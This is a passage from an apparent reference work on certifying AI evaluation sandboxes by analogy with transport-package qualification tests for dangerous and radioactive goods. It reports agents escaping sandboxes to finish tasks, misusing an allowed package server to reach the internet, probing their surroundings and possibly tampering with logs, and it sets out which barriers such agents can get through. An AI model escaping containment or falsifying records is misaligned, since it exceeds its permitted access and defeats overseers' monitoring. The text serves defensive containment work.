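Inference from earlier models is the cheapest method and the easiest to adopt without meaning to. UK AISI relied on it when it carried over its judgment that open internet access was an acceptable risk. Siddik reports the institute's finding that success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from roughly 10% to 50% over two years, so a class based on an old model can be out of date before the test begins. An earlier model's clean record may also mean only that it never found the gap. Anthropic's engineers write that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. They have seen Claude models escape a sandbox just to complete a task. Training can change behaviour as well as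 ability. OpenAI's research model had earned rewards for probing the systems around it, and tests of a similar model without that training might have given no warning.

The three methods probably work best in different places. Evaluators should assume the worst when they build the outer boundary, because a mistake there affects outsiders. Inside that boundary, they can relax restrictions in stages. They should use results from earlier models only to raise a new model's class.

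### Grading the evidence

Once the claim is written down, a certifier must decide how much the evidence supports it. Singh and colleagues' *AI Sandboxes* offers a method for this, which needs some adapting. Its eight-part description of a sandbox, S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R), matches the claim fairly well. The hazard class limits the system under test U. The configuration fixes the environment E, boundary B, monitoring M and means of intervention I, and the conditions restrict the inputs C. The evidence A and residual risk R carry over unchanged.

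Their own claims, however, are about whether system U showed some property in sandbox S, and whether that result supports a conclusion about using U in the real world. A containment certificate is about S, so the sandbox is the object under test and the AI system is part of the load on it.

The framework grades evidence on fifteen dimensions. Seven bear directly on most containment claims:

- containment itself, meaning the limits on possible harm
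- observability, or whether the records capture what happened
- controllability, or how widely testers can vary the scenarios
- attack and fault injection, or whether anyone tried credible attacks
- reproducibility
- openness to audit
- governance records, such as approvals and statements of residual risk

Another six matter for some claims: network realism, timing, the ability to move scenarios between tools, scalability, the inclusion of production hardware or software, and evidence that simulated results carry over to reality. The remaining two, the fidelity of sensors and surroundings and the realism of motors and machinery, mainly concern robots and industrial plant.

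Each dimension receives a grade of Strong, Moderate, Weak or Absent. If the public evidence is insufficient the grade is Unclear, which counts as Absent when somebody wants to rely on the claim. The weakest-link rule then becomes a formula:

L(D) = min e(d), taken over every d in Rel(D)

D is the claim, Rel(D) is the set of dimensions whose failure alone would defeat the argument, and e(d) is the grade on dimension d. L(D) is the highest grade the claim can have.

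Suppose an owner claims that no agent in a sandbox can reach the internet through the sandbox's package server. The claim depends on four dimensions, each rated Strong (3), Moderate (2), Weak (1) or Absent (0). Containment scores 3 because staff have tested the network rules and the emergency stop, and observability scores 3 because the logs are complete. Reproducibility scores 2 because most test results recur when staff repeat them. Attack injection scores 1 because the only attacks anyone tried were a few ordinary connection attempts, much like OpenAI's check of 6 July.

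L(D) = min(3, 3, 2, 1) = 1

The average of 2.25 would look respectable, but the claim is Weak. Raising reproducibility to 3 would not change that rating. If testers take control of the server and make a serious attempt to escape, attack injection might rise to 3, which would raise the claim to 2. The owner could also narrow the claim to "these recorded attempts failed", which does not depend on how realistic the attacks were. The narrower claim would be honest but of little use to a customer.

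The numbers here only rank the grades. Singh and colleagues use words because they think a numerical score would imply more precision than the evidence usually supports. They also stress that the result is not a probability of safety.

Under this rule, a tampered record can make the limit look higher than it is. If agents had altered the logs so that observability was really 0, the true limit would be 0, but a certifier who trusted the logs would still calculate 1. If the agents had only made a dimension other than the weakest look better, the calculated limit would not have changed.

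If either of two barriers could contain the agents alone, neither is strictly necessary, because the containment claim still holds when one fails. The claim does, however, require evidence that the barriers fail independently. OpenAI's package server and network controls did not fail independently.

### The agent sandbox taxonomy

Containment is only one of the fifteen dimensions, and a single grade for it would hide which barriers are strong. A taxonomy from March 2026 divides it into seven layers. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, the author's own page about it, scores each layer from 0 to 4. A layer scores 0 if nothing is enforced, 1 if the program can ignore the restriction, 2 if separate software enforces it but the operator can still reconfigure that software, 3 if the kernel enforces it irreversibly, and 4 if the thing to be protected or attacked doesn't exist inside the sandbox. The examples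 below come from the fuller scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*.

| Layer | Question | A weaker arrangement | A stronger arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | What separates the agent from the host computer? | Ordinary container (2) | Small virtual machine with its own kernel (4) |
| 2. Resource limits | Can it exhaust the processor, memory or disk? | Automatic end to a session (2) | Fixed allocation to a virtual machine (4) |
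| 3. Filesystem | What can it read, write or delete? | All the user's files (0) | Separate disk (4) |
| 4. Network | What can it communicate with? | Proxy setting that a program can bypass (1) | No network device (4) |
| 5. Credentials | Can it see or take secrets? | Every secret visible (0) | Outside service adds the key, so the agent never holds it (4) |
| 6. Action governance | Can it carry out destructive operations? | List of banned commands (1) | Agent only submits requests and cannot execute them (3) |
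| 7. Observability | Can anyone see what it did? | Start and stop records (1) | Tamper-evident log (3) |

A separate score from 0 to 3 measures how finely the operator can adjust each control. The strength scores form a "fingerprint". E2B, a commercial sandbox, scores 4, 4, 4, 2 and 1 on the first five layers, has no action governance, and scores 1 for observability. The scoring scheme's author says the most common arrangement is a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials, which gives a false sense of security. UK AISI's tests fit the first half of that description.

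When products are stacked, the taxonomy takes the higher score at each layer. For example, adding a policy tool called Warden to E2B raises the credentials score from 1 to 2 and fills the gap in action governance. A certifier can still apply the weakest-link rule by taking the best barrier within each layer and then looking for the weakest layer the claim depends on. Taking the higher score is safe only if the second product doesn't open a route around the first. Singh and colleagues likewise note that combined sandboxes may create a new bridge across the boundary.

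The scoring guide also sets fixed thresholds for each threat. It counts data theft as addressed when the filesystem, network and credential layers all score at least 2, which looks too lenient for Class 3. Using public information, the chief executive of Coder, a software vendor, estimated in TechRadar that the network boundary of OpenAI's July sandbox would score about 2. If he is right, the layer that failed had met the threshold. In other cases the rules are too strict. A sandbox with no network gets only partial credit against remote destruction if it lacks action governance, even though its agents cannot reach anything remote.

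He also pointed out that the taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails, and that its observability score does not measure how quickly an alert reaches a person. Nearly every score in the collection of 26 products, he noted, came from documentation rather than hands-on testing. The project offers a small program that testers can run inside a sandbox to check the scores. The program attempts real connections, so it would probably have detected the open network in Irregular's environments. But it cannot detect monitoring that runs outside the sandbox, where a good evaluator would put it.

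### What each barrier stops and costs

In the documentation for its programming agent Claude Code, Anthropic compares the common ways of isolating an agent. It says that the strength of containers depends on how they are set up, and that they cause little loss of speed. Anthropic rates virtual machines as excellent if configured correctly, but they slow the work considerably. gVisor, a software layer that handles a container's requests so that fewer reach the host's kernel, gets the same rating for strength, with a medium to high loss of speed. These ratings are for ordinary use, so a certifier would need evidence from attacks at the relevant hazard class.

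*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a more radical separation. On an ordinary computer, a virtual machine and the software that supervises it share parts of the processor, and a program can sometimes learn secrets from how those parts behave (a side channel). Guillotine would give the model its own processor cores and memory, with no physical path to the supervisor's memory. To use a network or a disk, the model would write a request in a small shared area. A supervising core would check the request and carry it out only if it was reasonable.

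The design has six levels of isolation: normal operation, restricted access, no access, reversible disconnection, cutting the cables, and destroying the equipment by fire, flood or other means. Relaxing the level requires the agreement of five of the seven administrators, while tightening it requires only three. If the supervising cores lose contact with the control console, the system powers down and disconnects.

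Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that all this makes a model more expensive to run, and they suggest that lawmakers could reduce the legal liability of owners who adopt it. Guillotine would also need special chips and, ideally, machine-checked proofs that the supervising software is correct. It remains a design proposal, and the problem it addresses played no known part in the 2026 escapes. An agent inside it could still misuse a connection that the supervisor permits, as OpenAI's agents misused the package server. Two of its ideas could help sooner. Evaluators could adopt the voting rule on ordinary machines. The console checks that the hardware and supervising software are genuine before it loads a model, and a certifier could use a similar check to confirm that a run used the certified configuration.

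| Barrier | What it mainly stops | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Access to other programs and files on the computer | An attack on the shared kernel; any open network connection | Careful set-up |
| Virtual machine | Most attacks on the host's kernel | A flaw in the virtualisation software; any open network connection | Slower runs, more administration |
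| Separate hardware, as in Guillotine | Leaks through shared parts of the processor | Misuse of permitted connections | Special chips, higher running costs |
| Allowlist | Connections to unlisted addresses | An attack on the gateway or a listed server; misuse of a listed service | Constant upkeep; missing tools |
| Air gap | All network traffic to outside systems | Infected storage devices; staff who carry something out | Staff must copy in every tool; no live services |

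Computing barriers and network barriers do different jobs, so spending on one cannot make up for neglecting the other. For Class 3 the air gap is the natural choice, and some scientists want it by default. But it creates a problem for outside evaluators, many of whom reach a model through its developer's online service. If the software that relays the model's commands stays connected to that service, an agent could attack the relay even though the sandbox has no direct connection to the outside. The certified configuration therefore has to include the relay, or the developer has to install the model inside the enclosure.

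### Whether a test sandbox should reach the internet

An air gap protects outsiders, but it also makes a test less like a real attack. TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) reports that some security specialists want sandboxes to have controlled internet access, which would break with a generation of practice. Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, argues that measuring a model's abilities requires conditions as close as possible to the real threat. TNW notes that his company has an interest in the matter.

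His argument still needs an answer. If a closed test understates what a model can do, the developer may release the model with weak safeguards, which could put far more people at risk than a single evaluation does. UK AISI opened its connection for a similar reason.

However, evaluators can bring much of the necessary realism inside the sandbox. The GPT-4 result shows that information can greatly change a score, but descriptions of flaws are text, so evaluators can copy them in along with software packages and documentation. Live services, active defenders and people who might be deceived are harder to copy. For these, evaluators can build imitations or recruit organisations and volunteers who agree to take part. The results will be somewhat less realistic, but the people who bear the risk will have accepted it.

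The fact that models are already being tested on the internet isn't a reason to certify the practice. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, told TNW that this is happening whether or not anyone intended it, which is a fair description of the summer. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of SentinelOne, another security firm, warned that there may be victims nobody knows about. If so, the total harm is greater than the known harm, and it would be a mistake to treat the known harm as the trade-off for realistic testing.

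In response, OpenAI aims to detect trouble faster, alerting its safety teams within 30 minutes when its most capable unreleased models do something concerning. That would be a large improvement, but Mythos 5's malicious package ran on fifteen real systems within about an hour, so some of them might well have run it before a 30-minute alert. Staff would also have to act on the alert immediately, which OpenAI's staff did not do in July. Lu adds that a shutdown may not undo changes an agent has already made to someone else's system.

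A certifier can still consider a connected sandbox if the claim is narrow enough, for instance that agents can only read from a short list of named sites. If agents can reach the open internet, no technical barrier would support the claim that their effects stay inside the sandbox. An evaluator who thinks the realism of open access is worth the risk should defend that decision openly, without a containment certificate.

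### A sample claim for a cyber evaluation

The following claim is for a fictional design type. The figures are illustrative, and testing would have to justify them.

> Design type A keeps the agents' traffic, messages, files and use of credentials inside the evaluation network during supervised hacking tests that last up to 72 hours and involve up to 200 copies of one AI system in Class 3 or below.

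| Part | Full wording |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Each agent works in its own virtual machine, on host computers that run nothing else. The model and the testing software run in the same locked network, which has no connection to outside systems. Staff load a fresh software library from scanned storage devices before each run. Records pass through a one-way link to a separate store within the network. A signed list identifies every component and version. |
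| Contents | The system's refusals and filters may be off. The user records the reasons for its hazard class before the run and treats an untested model as Class 3. |
| Conditions | The agents attack only simulated targets and receive only credentials that work nowhere else. Two trained people supervise at all times. They stop the run if an agent takes control of a host computer or if monitoring fails for five minutes. |
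| Effects | The claim covers network traffic, messages to anyone outside the test, any use of outside credentials, and any file or program that remains active after the run. |
| Boundary | The boundary encloses the evaluation network and the staff who operate it. The owner's other networks are outside. Staff erase and rebuild the machines before another run begins. |
| Assumed attack | The claim must hold even if agents control every virtual machine, the software library and one host computer. |
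| Exclusions | The claim does not cover deliberate sabotage by staff, leaks through radio or heat, or agent-written code that someone carries out and runs elsewhere. |

On the taxonomy's scale, this design would probably score 4 on each of the first five layers. It would score 0 for action governance, which it deliberately omits because evaluators want to see what the agents attempt. A tamper-evident log would earn a 3 for observability. These scores would be based on the design alone until somebody attacked a working copy.

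The exclusion for code that staff take out of the laboratory is awkward, because evaluators will want to study the attacks their agents write. An owner could remove the exclusion by adding a second closed laboratory to the configuration, but the certifier would then have to test that laboratory and the transfer of code between the two. Class 3, as defined here, also has no upper limit, so a certifier would have to attach a list of the specific attacks it covers. Without that list, the certificate would apply even to systems that nobody has yet imagined.

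## How packages for hazardous materials are qualified

The sample claim needs a list of the attacks it covers, and no such list can be complete. Transport regulators have a similar problem, because a lorry can crash in more ways than anyone could test. They therefore require a package design to pass a fixed set of tests, called qualification tests, before anyone may use it for a stated purpose. How severe the tests are depends on what the package will carry.

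Part 178 of Title 49 of the US Code of Federal Regulations sets rules for drums, boxes and other packagings for ordinary dangerous goods, and follows a United Nations model. For radioactive material, most countries base their law on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *Regulations for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material* (2025). Part 71 of Title 10 is the US counterpart for the more dangerous radioactive packages.

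### Grading the contents

Ordinary dangerous goods, such as flammable liquids and poisons, fall into three packing groups. Group I means great danger, Group II medium danger and Group III minor danger. *Testing of UN Standard Non-Bulk Packagings* (Woodbury, Natali and Hawk, 2020) gives the drop heights for packagings that hold solids as 1.8 metres for Group I, 1.2 metres for Group II and 0.8 metres for Group III.

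Testers drop six samples of a drum, each at least 95% full. Three land on the rim, and three land on the weakest point that the first drops didn't test, such as the closure or the welded seam. Plastic drums are first chilled to −18 °C or below, because cold makes plastic brittle. To pass, a drum must keep its contents in and show no damage likely to affect safety in transport, though a slight leak from the closure on impact is allowed if it stops at once. Testers also load three more samples for 24 hours with the weight each would carry at the bottom of a stack three metres high.

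The mark on a finished drum includes a letter for its rating. X permits contents from any group, Y permits Groups II and III, and Z permits only Group III. A shipper can therefore match a new chemical to an existing drum without repeating the drop test, provided the chemical doesn't damage the drum's material.

Radioactive material needs a finer scale, because the same amount of radioactivity can do very different harm depending on the substance. The IAEA gives each radionuclide a value called A2, measured in terabecquerels (TBq, a trillion atomic decays per second). A2 is 40 TBq for tritium and 0.002 TBq for americium-241. The IAEA sets each value using a model in which a package holding that amount breaks open. Roughly, somebody who stays close to the package for half an hour should receive no more than 50 millisieverts, the most that international standards let a radiation worker receive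 in any one year.

A2 applies to material that could disperse. A1, which is usually higher, applies to "special form" material, meaning a solid or sealed capsule that has passed its own impact and heat tests.

A Type A package may hold up to A2, or up to A1 in special form. According to Opperman (2020), in *Testing Type A Packagings*, its tests simulate rough handling and minor mishaps:

- a water spray equivalent to 5 centimetres of rain an hour, for at least an hour
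- a drop of between 0.3 and 1.2 metres, with the heaviest packages falling the least
- a stacking load of at least five times the package's own weight, for 24 hours
- a 6-kilogram steel bar that falls one metre onto the weakest part

The package must not lose any of its contents, and the highest radiation level at its surface must not rise by more than 20%. Packages with very little surface radiation get a small fixed allowance instead. Nobody expects a Type A package to survive a serious crash. If one breaks open, the limit on its contents protects the people nearby.

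Type B packages hold more than that, up to the limits in their certificates, so they have to survive the crash. Spent nuclear fuel travels in Type B packages, which engineers usually call casks or flasks. Type C packages carry the largest quantities by air. One specimen undergoes a 9-metre drop, a crush, a blow from a pointed steel probe and an hour-long fire, one after another. A second specimen hits an unyielding target at 90 metres per second (324 km/h).

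| Grade | Permitted contents | What the package should withstand | Main impact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing Group III | Goods of minor danger | Normal transport | 0.8 m drop |
| Packing Group II | Goods of medium danger | Normal transport | 1.2 m drop |
| Packing Group I | Goods of great danger | Normal transport | 1.8 m drop |
| Type A | Radioactive material up to A2, or A1 in special form | Rough handling and minor mishaps | 0.3 to 1.2 m drop |
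| Type B | Larger amounts, as certified | Serious accidents | 9 m drop |
| Type C | The largest amounts sent by air | Aircraft crashes | Impact at 90 m/s |

### The Type B accident sequence

American law calls the Type B tests "hypothetical accident conditions". The online Code of Federal Regulations, in eCFR's *Package, Special Form, and LSA-III Tests*, gives them in this order:

1. The specimen falls 9 metres onto a flat, essentially unyielding surface.
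2. A steel plate one metre square, weighing 500 kilograms, falls 9 metres onto the specimen. This crush test applies only to packages that weigh no more than 500 kilograms, are no denser than water, and hold more than 1,000 A2 of material that is not in special form. (Packages of fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, need it even with smaller contents.)
3. The specimen falls 1 metre onto the end of an upright steel bar 15 centimetres across.
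4. A fire with an average flame temperature of at least 800 °C engulfs the specimen for 30 minutes. Testers may not cool it afterwards, and anything still alight has to burn itself out.
5. A separate, undamaged specimen withstands the water pressure found at a depth of 15 metres.

The IAEA sequence uses the same loads with some differences. A light package undergoes the crush test instead of the 9-metre drop, whereas in the United States it undergoes both. The IAEA tells testers to order the drops so that the fire that follows does the most damage, while the American order is fixed. The immersion lasts eight hours, and testers may use either the burnt specimen or a fresh one. Packages with contents above 100,000 A2 must also withstand an hour under 200 metres of water without the containment system rupturing. The United States adopted the crush test and the 200-metre immersion in a 1995 rule,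 published on govinfo.

Light packages undergo the crush test because a fall alone does them little damage. A 100-kilogram package that falls 9 metres hits the ground with about 9 kilojoules of energy, while the steel plate dropped on it in the crush test delivers about 44 kilojoules. In a real accident, heavier cargo could similarly land on a light package.

Fissile material raises another danger, since water that leaks into a package can help start a chain reaction. Designers can either immerse the damaged package in 0.9 metres of water and show that it stays dry inside, or skip that test by assuming that water gets in and showing that no chain reaction would follow.

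#### Why the damage accumulates

The same specimen goes through both the drops and the fire, because an accident can combine them. A lorry might hit a bridge support, fall onto a broken girder and then burn. A package that could pass each test on a fresh specimen might fail when the damage accumulates. The bar may strike where the fall has already crushed the outer layers, and if it tears the insulation, the fire can heat the seals through the gap. The IAEA requires any thermal protection to remain effective after the drops.

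The damage also continues after the flames go out, because heat stored in the outer layers moves inwards. The seals may reach their highest temperature some time later, so testers or analysts have to track the temperatures until the package is clearly cooling.

The regulations fix the severity of each load but leave some conditions to the tester, who must choose whatever is worst for the package. A dropped package must land in the position expected to do the most damage. Under the American rules, the surrounding air must be at the least favourable temperature between −29 °C and 38 °C, and the pressure inside the package must normally be the highest expected in ordinary use. The tester could misjudge which position is worst, so Woodbury and colleagues advise auditors who watch drum tests to ask how the tester found the weakest point.

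#### Why an unyielding surface matters

Ignoring air resistance, the speed at the end of a 9-metre fall is:

v = √(2gh) = √(2 × 9.81 × 9) ≈ 13.3 metres per second, or 48 km/h

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height. The damage depends on how quickly the package stops and where the energy goes, so the test can be severe even though lorries and trains go much faster than this. The IAEA defines the target as a surface so rigid that making it more rigid would not significantly increase the damage. Nearly all the energy therefore goes into the package, about 8.8 megajoules for a 100-tonne cask.

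The average deceleration, as a multiple of gravity, is the height of the fall divided by the distance over which the package stops. If a cask's outer layers crush by 10 centimetres in a 9-metre drop, the average deceleration is 9 ÷ 0.1, or 90 times gravity. If soil and the wreckage of a vehicle also gave way, so that the cask stopped over a metre, it would be only 9 times gravity. A cask can therefore hit most real objects at well over 48 km/h without being damaged more than it is in the test. Solid rock and massive bridge abutments are more like the test surface, and a fast enough collision with either could be more severe than the test.

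### Leak limits and a worked example

A Type B package may come out of the tests dented and charred and still pass. The IAEA judges it by what escapes and how much radiation gets through:

- After the tests for normal transport, the package may lose no more than one millionth of A2 per hour.
- After the accident sequence, it may lose no more than A2 in total over one week. For krypton-85, a gas, the limit is 100 TBq.
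- After the accident sequence, the radiation level one metre from its surface may not exceed 10 millisieverts per hour.

Designers may not rely on filters or a mechanical cooling system to meet the leak limits.

A fictional package holds 50 TBq of caesium-137 as a powder. Caesium-137 is a product of nuclear fission with a half-life of about 30 years, and 50 TBq of it weighs about 16 grams. The A2 value for caesium-137 is 0.5 TBq in the IAEA draft of March 2025, which was prepared for the current edition. The package therefore holds 100 times A2 and needs a Type B design.

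| Condition | Calculation | Permitted loss | Approximate mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal transport | 0.5 TBq × 0.000001 | 500,000 becquerels per hour | 0.16 micrograms per hour |
| After the accident sequence | 0.5 TBq × 1 | 0.5 TBq in one week | 0.16 grams in one week |

Averaged over the week, the accident limit allows a leak nearly 6,000 times faster than the normal limit does. Package handlers might be exposed to a normal leak every working day, whereas severe accidents are rare and emergency crews can clear the area around them.

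The accident limit does not increase with the amount a package holds. This package may lose 1% of its contents, but one holding 500 TBq could lose only 0.1%. In both cases the permitted loss equals the most a Type A package could hold, so a Type B package that has been through the accident sequence should release no more than a Type A package that has lost all its contents.

Testers load a package with harmless surrogate contents instead of radioactive caesium before dropping it. They then measure how fast a gas leaks past the seals and calculate how much of the real contents could escape through the same gap. Like the A2 values, the result depends partly on a model.

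Those values can change while the tests stay the same. The previous IAEA edition gave 0.6 TBq for caesium-137, so both leak limits have fallen by a sixth. The World Nuclear Transport Institute, an industry body, reports in *SSR-6 (Rev. 2)* (2025) that the new edition revises many of these values and allows ten years for the change.

### How researchers justified the tests

The basic Type B loads date from the 1960s and were based in good part on engineering judgement. Most of the evidence that they are severe enough came later, from a few crashes and a series of risk studies.

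In the late 1970s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, crash-tested old, full-size spent-fuel casks. They drove lorries and a rail wagon carrying casks into a concrete wall, and ran a locomotive into a cask on a trailer at a level crossing. The speeds ranged from roughly 100 to 135 km/h. They also burned a cask for much longer than the half-hour that regulations require. The crashes wrecked the vehicles but did far less damage to the casks.

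These crashes were mainly meant to test whether computer calculations and scale models could predict the damage, though they are often taken as proof that casks are safe. The accuracy of those predictions matters because a designer can get approval without wrecking a full-size cask. Under eCFR's *Package Approval Standards*, an applicant may test a specimen or a scale model, or use another method. The IAEA also accepts calculation and reasoned argument if the methods are reliable or err on the side of caution. The Sandia predictions were good enough to support this approach. The crashes were much weaker evidence of how often a modern cask would fail, because there were only a few and they used obsolete casks.

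Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board staged an even more public test in July 1984, sending an unmanned locomotive and three coaches at 160 km/h into a fuel flask lying across the track. The locomotive was destroyed, while the flask lost only a trace of its internal pressure. The Board's engineers concluded that the regulatory 9-metre drop had been harder on the flask, because crumpling the train had absorbed much of the collision's energy. The comparison supports the argument for an unyielding target, but it is limited evidence about accidents in general because it covers only one flask and one kind of collision.

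Risk studies can cover far more accidents than engineers could stage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear material, published its first large assessment of transport risks in 1977 and found the risks small. That assessment relied heavily on assumptions about how casks would fail. Studies in 1987 and 2000 combined records of road and rail accidents with calculations of the forces and temperatures a cask would experience.

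The NRC's 2014 *Spent Fuel Transportation Risk Assessment* (NUREG-2125) examined two rail casks and one truck cask in more detail. It modelled impacts on an unyielding surface at up to 193 km/h, four times the speed in the regulatory drop, and three-hour fires around the rail casks. It estimated that if a shipment had an accident, the chance of any radioactive release was about one in a billion. Fuel sealed inside an additional welded canister would not escape in any accident the report considered.

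A figure that small can't be measured directly, because nobody has observed a billion accidents. It depends on records of ordinary crashes, models of the casks, and the assumption that workers build and close the casks properly. Researchers have checked the crash records and cask models for decades. Estimates of accident risk fell from study to study, largely because better models replaced cautious guesses.

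In its 2006 report *Going the Distance?*, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, found no fundamental technical barrier to moving spent fuel safely. Its main technical concern was that a few extreme accidents might involve fires that surrounded a package for much longer than 30 minutes, and it asked the NRC for more analysis. A fire that long had already occurred in 2001, when a freight train carrying flammable liquid burned for days in a Baltimore railway tunnel, most intensely in the first few hours. The NRC modelled three spent-fuel packages in that fire and calculated that any release would have been smaller than A2.

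American railways also adopted an operating rule that when a train carrying spent fuel is due to meet a train carrying flammable liquid or gas in a two-track tunnel, one must wait outside until the other has gone through. The package test stayed at 30 minutes, but the rule made an accident that might exceed it less likely.

The Type B tests don't represent deliberate attacks, because an attacker, unlike a fire or a steel bar, can look for a better way in. The National Academies committee did not review the classified research on terrorist attacks or examine such attacks in depth.

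### Approval by governments and certification by manufacturers

Regulators approve a design, and the owner may then build many packages to it. The test specimen has to represent that design, so the IAEA tells testers to inspect it before testing and record any defect or departure from the drawings. A package that has been through the accident sequence can usually only be studied afterward, not used. The packages that go into service have never had the full test, so their safety depends on being built to match the tested specimen and kept in that condition. Owners therefore check each new package before its first shipment and do further checks before every journey.

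Type B and Type C designs need approval from a competent authority, the IAEA's term for a body that a government has designated for the purpose. In the United States this is normally the NRC. The approval certificate identifies the drawings, the containment system and the permitted contents, including their physical and chemical form. It also lists any extra controls needed for loading and transport, and gives an expiry date.

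A Type B(U) package, where U stands for unilateral, generally needs approval only from the country where its design originated. Type B(M) packages depart from some of the standard requirements, for instance because they will travel only in a mild climate. These packages, and most packages for fissile material, need multilateral approval, meaning approval from every country on the route.

The IAEA also has a "special arrangement" under which the authorities may approve a shipment that cannot meet all the rules, if other precautions make up for the shortfall. The certificate must describe those precautions, and it does not count as a general approval of the package.

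Ordinary drums and most Type A packages go through a less demanding process. A manufacturer can test a drum design, or have someone else test it, and then mark each drum as compliant. Transport law calls this certification even though it doesn't require an independent body, so the word has a looser meaning here than elsewhere in this reference. The manufacturer may instead use an independent agency recognised by the US Department of Transportation, and the drum then carries that agency's symbol. In both cases, the mark identifies who is responsible for the claim that the drum complies.

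Opperman notes that a Type A package needs no approval from a competent authority unless the design carries fissile material. Whoever certifies the package must keep evidence that it meets the rules, and the IAEA requires the sender to give the authority such evidence on request. This creates a conflict of interest, because manufacturers judge their own products. Regulators accept this where the contents can do only limited harm, but they require someone other than the manufacturer to examine the evidence before the package is used if a failure could do much more.

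#### Changes and retesting

Under the rules for drums that Woodbury and colleagues describe, a new drum normally counts as a different packaging, and needs its own qualification tests, if it differs from the tested one in structural design, size, material, wall thickness or manner of construction. A change in surface treatment alone or a reduction in height doesn't require new tests. Regulators have judged in advance that these changes are harmless, so manufacturers don't have to repeat every test after every alteration.

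American rules require even an unchanged design to be retested periodically, at least once a year for drums and other single packagings and at least every two years for combination packagings, in which an outer box holds smaller containers. These retests can reveal a gradual decline in production quality that nobody recorded as a change. Each retest needs a signed report that identifies the design, describes the tests and gives the results. A user of the packaging can ask to see the report.

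For Type B designs, the owner must get the NRC's approval before changing anything specified in the certificate. Calculations or results from a similar design may be enough to support a small change, but a different closure or shock absorber may require new tests.

Packages can also deteriorate with age, as seals harden, metal corrodes and radiation weakens some materials. The 2025 edition of the IAEA regulations requires applicants to explain how they have accounted for ageing in every package design they submit for approval. According to WNTI, it also prohibits using packages after 31 December 2035 if they date from the 1985 editions and never needed government approval.

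## Whether package tests can apply to a system that learns

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to qualify AI sandboxes with tests like those for transport packages, so the comparison here combines two separate literatures. The nearest proposals borrow from other fields. *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI*, a forum post, applies the four laboratory biosafety levels to AI and suggests that a model's ability to copy itself might stand in for infectivity. Like package types, biosafety levels depend on the danger of what is being contained, but they have no close equivalent to a fixed accident sequence. *Towards a Secure Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Elahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes an "operational qualification" for AI systems, based on certification tests for people.

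Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, sets conditions for package designers who want to use an engineering code written for something else. They should show that the code was developed for structures of similar design and material, with similar loads and similar consequences of failure. The code must also deal adequately with possible failure modes and safety margins. An AI sandbox fails the conditions on design and loads, because dropping a server nine metres doesn't test the virtual machine running on it.

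The numbers in the package rules are therefore useless here. The method might carry over: specifying a severe set of faults, applying them to a specimen, measuring what escapes, and then approving every copy of the design. Whether it works depends on facts about packages that are so obvious regulators rarely need to defend them.

### What makes a package test informative

The accident tests are over quickly, and the certificate then covers years of journeys. Six facts make this reasonable:

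- The load does not adapt. A fire doesn't try something else when the insulation holds.
- A package that survives a severe load will normally survive milder loads of the same kind.
- The contents are inert, and somebody can measure how dangerous they are.
- The tested specimen matches the packages that go into service.
- Testers can measure a leak.
- Records of real accidents show how severe the tests are by comparison.

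An AI model learns its behaviour in training rather than following rules written by a programmer. In most evaluations the model stays fixed during a run, but the agent can still use what it discovers along the way. In the 2026 incidents, some agents left notes and accounts that later agents used. A model can therefore get better at escaping without further training.

### A load that looks for a way out

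Package testers look for weak points. When engineers at SRNL, a US nuclear laboratory, planned drop tests for a drum package, they chose positions that would challenge the lids and closures. Their search ended once the package was dropped. An agent keeps searching during the test and, unlike a package, can tamper with the equipment. Siddik concludes from the July incidents that an evaluation environment is part of the threat model and cannot be treated as neutral apparatus.

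A fixed list of attacks would therefore show only that a sandbox holds against the attacks on the list. The obvious remedy is to use testers who also adapt. The American guidance of October 2026 recommends having both people and AI systems test controls before anyone relies on those controls, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Adaptive testers make the test more realistic but less repeatable, because two good testers will take different routes and the result depends partly on their skill. An AI tester also needs its own containment, and the guidance allows AI testers only where their out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems.

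Relating severe loads to mild ones is a separate difficulty. Heat and impact have scales that engineers understand. Nuclear Engineering International's *Testing to the extreme* describes work by C. Ito that put a spent-fuel cask through the regulatory fire, then analysed how it would respond to a severe fire after a collision with a tanker lorry. Engineers can extrapolate from one fire to the other because the same laws of heat flow govern both. Even here, ranking loads by severity is imperfect, since a long fire at a moderate temperature may damage a seal more than a short, hot one.

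Agents have no comparable scale. A sandbox might contain a highly skilled agent but fail to contain a weaker one that tries a different route. Persistence also varies separately from skill, and Anthropic's models differed in whether they stopped after recognising a real target. A sandbox that contains one model therefore won't necessarily contain every model that scores lower on a hacking test.

Testers can recover some of the ordering by starting past the inner barriers, with full control of every virtual machine. The result then covers any agent that would have gained only part of that control, whatever method it used. Testers don't need to estimate how well a future agent would attack the inner machines, much as using an unyielding surface in a drop test spares engineers from estimating how soft the ground would be in a real crash. The testers still have to attack the remaining barrier,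 though, and their skill matters there.

### Contents that nobody can measure directly

A fifty-terabecquerel caesium-137 source has the same activity whatever package it is in and whichever competent laboratory measures it. A model has no such fixed number. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an observed rate of harm depends not only on the model but also on how testers provoke it, the rule for scoring answers, the assumed threat and the sampling method. Testers can therefore change the rate without changing the model.

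Package rules deal with uncertain contents by assuming the worst. According to Sandia National Laboratories, a package must remain incapable of a nuclear chain reaction after the accident tests even if its contents are in their "most reactive credible configuration". Evaluators who put every untested model in the top hazard class are doing something similar. Physicists can calculate how a known mass of uranium would behave in its worst arrangement, but no one can calculate a model's most dangerous credible behaviour. The certifier therefore has to define the worst case by listing the powers the attacker is assumed to have.

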